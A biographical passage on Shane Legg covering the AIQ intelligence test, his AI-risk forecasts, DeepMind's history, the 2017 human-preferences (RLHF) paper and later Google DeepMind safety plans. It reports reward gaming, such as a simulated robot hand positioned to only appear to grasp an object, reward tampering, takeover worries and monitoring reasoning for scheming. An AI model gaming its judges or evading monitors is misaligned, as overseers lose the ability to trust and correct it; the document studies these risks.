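Legg and Joel Veness, a researcher at the University of Alberta, built the kind of practical test that Legg had suggested in his thesis. In their 2011 paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

The universal intelligence measure covers infinitely many environments, and nobody can run them all or calculate the complexity of each. Legg and Veness avoided both problems by generating programs from random bits and treating each program as an environment. They ran the agent in each one for a fixed number of cycles and averaged its rewards. Random bits produce any given short program more often than any given long one, so the average needs no further weighting.

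They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols for operations such as moving along a tape, adding one to a number and repeating a loop. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random value. In each cycle, the program runs with the agent's recent actions as input. The first number it writes becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the second becomes the agent's observation. If a program copies the agent's latest action into the reward, for example, the agent should always choose the action with the highest number.

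To deal with the halting problem, Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, which left about 90% of the programs. They also ran every program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed. In the reversed version of the example, the lowest-numbered action is best. An agent that acts at random does as well in one version as it does badly in the other, so it scores zero.

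They compared six agents, which finished in the expected order over trials of 100,000 cycles. The random agent came last. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations, came next, followed by Q(0), a standard learner that also uses observations. Q(λ), which passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps, did better, and HLQ(λ), which uses the self-adjusting learning rate from Hutter and Legg's 2007 paper, did better still. MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation to AIXI that Veness had developed with Hutter and others, came first. It did relatively worse in shorter trials because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn.

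Legg and Veness then varied the power of MC-AIXI. Its score rose steadily as it did more planning in each cycle. Letting it use more of its history stopped helping at a depth of 8, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

These results are encouraging but limited. Legg and Veness judged the test partly by whether it put the agents in the order they expected, so the results could not show that this order was correct. They also used only one language, BF, and called the measure's dependence on the choice of language perhaps its most worrying potential problem. Small changes to BF, such as using 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5, made no qualitative difference. Legg and Veness did not test people. In a related test by other researchers, people did no better than a simple table-based learner. Legg and Veness suspected this was because that test's environments had a simple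 random structure, which suits algorithms better than people.

### The 2011 interview

In 2011 Legg answered questions about AI risk for the forum LessWrong. Assuming that no catastrophe interrupted progress, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median estimate had hardly changed since 2009, but the late end of his range was now much later.

Legg ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he put the chance within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely, because he expected that a superintelligent machine that set out to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

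He expected that the people who understood a human-level system would probably be the ones to scale it up, and that it would then likely start improving itself. That improvement could be very fast, or it could stall if extra computing power brought ever smaller gains.

Legg thought work on the risks needed much more money, but that the larger obstacle was cultural. He expected serious study to stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI might come in their lifetimes. He also worried that once they did, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

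### Why build it?

By then Legg was helping to build the technology he ranked as the century's greatest danger. Given his estimates, one could ask why he didn't work only on safety or try to persuade others to stop. The interviewer asked a version of this question, whether researchers should find out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI.

Legg called this a "chicken and egg issue". Nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so he thought any abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. One reader objected that researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that they were safe, and only then explore them. This is a fair point if such verification is possible, but nobody in 2011 had a method for it.

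He had outlined an alternative in August 2009, in a blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. He understood the Singularity Institute to want a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system, and he thought betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", meant almost certain failure. He preferred an organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team made serious progress, everyone would focus on making its design as safe as possible. The Birkbeck lecture gives another part of the answer, which is that Legg expected many groups to be working on AGI whether or not he joined them.

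Hassabis had a related hope that the best researchers would work together on one careful project, so that they would not have to race each other.

The weakness of both plans is that they need the leading team to have time for safety work near the end, when competition is likely to be strongest. DeepMind's success made this harder. Elon Musk, an early investor, did not want Google to control the technology and helped found a rival, OpenAI, in December 2015. According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis later told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. Still, the field might not have been safer without DeepMind, because other groups could have taken its place.

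### The Atari system

In December 2013, DeepMind announced its best-known early result, a program that learned to play Atari video games. The program received the pixels on the screen and the score, but no rules or advice. It used Q-learning, the same family of methods as Q(0) and Q(λ), but replaced the table of values with a deep neural network because no table could hold every possible screen.

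Earlier attempts at this combination tended to be unstable. One reason is that successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so the network keeps adjusting to the latest scene and overwriting what it learned before. The DeepMind researchers stored the program's experiences and trained the network on random samples of them, old and recent. Using the same design and settings for all seven games, the program beat earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three.

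Volodymyr Mnih and Koray Kavukcuoglu led the technical work. Legg is not listed as an author on the 2013 paper. He is one of 19 authors listed on the longer version that *Nature* published in 2015, which credits him with helping to frame the problem and manage the project, and credits others with developing the algorithms. The system did reflect his long-standing view that intelligence means succeeding in many environments. In the 2011 interview, he had said AGI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw input and transfer its understanding between them. The Atari program met part of that description, but it learned each game from scratch.

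### The sale to Google

DeepMind had no product and was running short of money. In 2013 Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, decided not to lead a planned $65 million investment round, and DeepMind raised just over $25 million instead. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, told Hassabis that building the computing infrastructure he needed would take much of his career, and that Google already had it. Facebook also made an offer, which the founders used as leverage.

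Google's negotiator first proposed about $10 million for each of 30 to 40 core researchers, or $300–400 million in total. The final price was $650 million, according to tianpan.co. Google announced the purchase on 26 January 2014. Hassabis had left the board two days earlier, and on 3 February Companies House received notice that all three founders were no longer directors. They continued to run the laboratory.

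tianpan.co lists three conditions of the sale: an independent ethics and safety board with authority over the use of DeepMind's technology across Google, a ban on military applications, and DeepMind's control of its own research from London. TBPN Digest mentions a ban on weapons and an independent committee to oversee the deployment of AGI, which may be a narrower role than the board's.

tianpan.co credits the demands to Hassabis and Suleyman, and Suleyman with much of the bargaining. Legg's stated views make it very likely that he supported the safety terms, but neither account gives him a role in negotiating them.

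By 2026 little remained of the conditions of the sale. The ethics board met once, at Musk's company SpaceX, and Google never published its membership. Google's general AI Principles later replaced the board. DeepMind kept its London headquarters but lost much of its independence in 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI laboratories. The military ban also weakened. In 2024 DeepMind staff circulated a letter protesting Google's military contracts, and in February 2025 Google removed from its principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

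Hassabis has since told Mallaby that safety "isn't about governance structures" and that a board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis. This board is poor evidence for that view, because it met only once and Google never gave it a chance to act.

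## Chief scientist and Chief AGI Scientist at Google, 2014–2026

### Hiring, research and safety

Legg stayed at DeepMind after the sale and kept the title of chief scientist. By January 2017, when Sam Shead profiled him for Business Insider, he spent much of his time on hiring and on deciding where the research should go next. He also led the company's safety work.

Legg was frank with recruits about the risks, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. In 2019 he recruited Marcus Hutter, his former doctoral supervisor, as a senior research scientist. He also started a group for employees interested in AGI, where they presented ideas to each other and heard outside speakers. By 2023 it had about 600 members, around a quarter of the staff.

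Legg still co-wrote technical papers, including one in 2018 on IMPALA, a system for training an agent on many computers at once. Many copies of the agent gather experience and send it to a central learner. By the time the experience arrives, the learner has been updated and no longer matches the version that produced it, so the system reweights the data to correct for the difference.

Legg became a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in 2019, according to Lessie AI, and TIME put him on its 2023 list of influential people in AI.

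### Learning from human preferences

Legg's intelligence measure and DeepMind's Atari program both relied on a reward supplied by the environment, such as the score in an Atari game. Most useful tasks don't come with one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer could write a formula that roughly captures the goal, but the robot might score well on it without producing what anyone wanted.

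DeepMind and its rival OpenAI collaborated on the paper. Paul Christiano of OpenAI and Jan Leike of DeepMind are the first two of its six authors, and Legg is the fifth. The researchers wanted people to be able to teach an agent a task that they could recognise but could not demonstrate or define. An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, so having a person reward every action would take far too long. The researchers therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and the agent learned from its predictions.

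Three processes run side by side. The agent practises to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. Software picks pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who chooses the better one or calls them equal. If the person can't compare them, the researchers discard the pair. The reward model is fitted to all the choices made so far, which changes the reward the agent is trained to maximise.

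The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the totals are 2 and 1, for example, P is about 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same P, because only the difference matters. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

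To train the model, the researchers used the same −log₂ p score that Legg had worked with as a student at Waikato. The 73% prediction scores about 0.45 bits if the person picks the first clip and about 1.9 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the model to make the total score as small as possible. People sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random. This keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so a single mistake can't add more than about 4.3 bits.

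To try to ask useful questions, they also trained several reward models on different samples of the choices and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. The method was rough, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent so they could check its performance afterwards. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds over each comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one that received the true reward.

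The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than a standard agent trained on the real score. Agents rarely overtake another car by accident, so they seldom discover what earns points, but the contractors gave the agent credit for getting closer to overtaking.

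The feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. For an Atari game, the labour would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so reducing the feedback further would have brought little gain.

The more important tests were on behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result is weaker evidence that untrained people could teach it to do the same.

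When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless identical rallies. People therefore have to keep judging as the agent changes. OpenAI's blog post about the work described a different failure, in which a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the grasp looked real to the people judging the clips.

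### What the method became

Researchers later replaced the clips with pairs of written answers, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to train language models to summarise text in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022, and then to train ChatGPT. It is probably the most widely used research that carries Legg's name. The contractors' inconsistent judgements may have held back the Atari results in 2017, and inconsistency remains a difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) examines how to learn from people who disagree.

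A harder problem is that people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Legg and four colleagues suggested addressing this by training helper agents on simpler tasks and using them to help people evaluate the next, more capable agent. Someone judging a long computer program, for instance, could have one helper look for bugs and another summarise what the program does. The plan works only if the helpers are reliable, since an error in one round could carry over into the next.

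*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Legg, studies agents whose reward signal is wrong because a sensor is faulty or because they have tampered with it.

Christiano has long been concerned about the risk of an AI takeover, partly because training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. The robot hand did this harmlessly. The 2017 method gives an agent a reason to please its judges, which is not quite the same as doing what they want. But the work was not necessarily a mistake, because a hand-written reward formula can be gamed in the same way, and usually more easily.

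### Chief AGI Scientist

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis became the new unit's chief executive and Legg became its Chief AGI Scientist. In the announcement, Hassabis wrote that the unit needed to work faster and make decisions more simply, and would combine the two laboratories' researchers with Google's computing power.

TIME reported that year that Legg led the technical AGI safety team, which tries to make very capable AI systems behave as their developers intend. Other people have since run the work day to day. In December 2023 Legg announced that Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, would lead a new safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area. A 2024 summary of the laboratory's safety research, written by Rohin Shah, Dragan and a colleague, lists Shah and Dragan among the leads and Legg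 as executive sponsor. Legg therefore seems to set the direction and represent the work at the top of the company.

Legg told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the alignment problem by 2028. "It may not be as hard as we think," he said. Early researchers had expected that even getting machines to understand human values would be very difficult. Legg argued that later work had largely dealt with this, but that many pessimists had not updated their views. He said Google was aligning Gemini, its new model, with much the same techniques as other companies used, and might need "more interesting" ones a generation or two later.

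These odds are less reassuring given his other forecast, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. If the two outcomes were independent, there would be a 15% chance of having such AI by then without knowing how to make it safe. They probably are not, since Legg expects more capable systems to be easier to align in some respects, but he was still accepting a considerable risk. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and advocacy group, told TIME that risks of this size justify halting development.

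Legg was the last of eight authors on *Levels of AGI*, a November 2023 paper led by Meredith Ringel Morris, also of Google DeepMind. It proposes grading AI systems on both performance and generality instead of arguing about a single threshold. A "competent" general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The paper rates ChatGPT and its competitors "emerging", one level below competent. Like Legg's thesis, the scheme grades systems on their abilities, regardless of how they work.

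### "System Two Safety"

Legg set out his own idea for a safe AGI in a short talk, *System Two Safety*, on 9 December 2023 (Legg, 2023). The title refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Legg suggested that the best approach might be "the obvious thing", and asked the audience to tell him why it was a terrible idea.

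Legg's modest target was for a safe AGI to be at least as ethical, and as well aligned with human values, as a competent and highly ethical person. He agreed that developers should aim higher, but thought even this level would be real progress, because such a person would not try to do anything catastrophic.

Legg then set out three requirements for any system of this kind. It must understand the world, including people and their ethics, at least as well as a person does, because a powerful agent that poorly understands consequences will make mistakes no competent person would make. For the same reason, its reasoning must be at least as good and reliable as a person's. Its developers must also specify clearly which values and ethics it should follow.

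Legg thought future AI models might meet the first two requirements within a few years. He did not expect the third to be too hard for fairly normal human values, because a model that understands people already has a representation of those values, and developers only need to point to it. He therefore argued that "a safe system has to be a very capable system."

A competent, ethical person facing a hard decision considers the options, predicts what each would lead to, and judges the results against their values. Legg finally proposed combining these parts in software that makes an AI model go through the same process before every action. He argued that if the three requirements were fully met, the agent would consistently choose the most ethical action at least as well as a competent person could.

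Even if Legg's three requirements are necessary, they are not sufficient, because none of them ensures that the agent acts on the values its developers specified. A con man may understand ethics well, reason clearly and know which rules he is supposed to follow, and still break them. Legg's best answer is that the software around the model picks the action that the ethical assessment rates highest, so anything else the model might be inclined to do should not matter.

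But the same model makes the predictions and the ethical assessments. If its training has rewarded answers that only look good to the people grading them, its assessments may also look good and be wrong. Christiano worries about this, and deliberation alone doesn't solve the problem. The plan also needs a way to check that the reasoning the model displays is honest and determines what it does. With that check, Legg's proposal still has a practical advantage over an agent that acts on instinct, because it leaves a record of reasons that someone can inspect.

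Google DeepMind's later safety plan relies less on training the model correctly. Shah, Legg and 28 colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. They planned for systems at the virtuoso level, which they thought could plausibly exist by 2030. They focused on two dangers: people misusing a system, and a system knowingly acting against its developers' intentions. They proposed to reduce the second danger by training the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. They also proposed to monitor the model and restrict its access as if that training had failed.

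### Forecasts and the Hassabis reshuffle

In December 2025 Legg discussed his forecasts with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *The arrival of AGI*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he described a scale with three main points. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people typically can. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence goes beyond that. He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

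Aigazine reports that Legg was recruiting a senior economist to lead research on the economy after AGI.

Google reorganised the laboratory on 5 August 2026, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced to staff and the public in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had helped to lead the Atari work, took over daily operations. At the time, the company's next flagship model was months late, and it had lost several senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

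Legg was still Chief AGI Scientist six weeks later, when *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported on his next project.

### The DeepMind Institute

The DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026, publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, are its directors, and Legg is also managing editor. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute's aim as making complex research accessible to the public and showing a range of views. The institute states that its essays do not represent Google's official position.

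The early essays differ. Legg usually defines AGI in terms of a single agent, whereas Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that it may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. In an essay, Hassabis proposes a US-led body to test the most advanced models before release, and allows for a coordinated slowdown if the situation becomes serious enough.

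Shah and Dragan's essay addresses the weak point in "System Two Safety". Many current models work through a problem in readable text before answering, which lets developers look for signs of scheming or deception, and Shah and Dragan want to preserve this. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, they suggest limiting how much step-by-step computation a model can do without leaving a readable trace, or requiring developers to show that a less transparent model is just as easy to monitor. They criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in transparency. Using a competitor as the example suited Google, but such limits would also apply to Google's models.

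In an interview with the Financial Times for the launch, Legg said that AI was advancing very quickly and that its capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for companies to slow the release of their most advanced models without pausing entirely. Legg gave the idea mild support, calling it "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but said the details needed serious discussion. This position is compatible with his 2023 view that safe systems have to be capable, provided that developers hold back a capable system until they can show it is safe.

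He also rejected claims that AGI had already arrived. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, says that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had declared the start of the AGI era after releasing Astra, and that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had agreed. Legg, Hassabis and Manyika use a stricter definition in the institute's launch essay, where AGI has to show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. But Legg thought Astra, though impressive, fell short of even OpenAI's definition, which is the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

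In the same interview he repeated his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. He had told TIME that he first made the 2028 prediction more than twenty years earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. On 25 November 2026 he reportedly raised the figure to 65% "before 2028". If so, the change was larger than the percentages suggest, because "before 2028" left only thirteen months and excluded 2028 itself, which "by 2028" can include.
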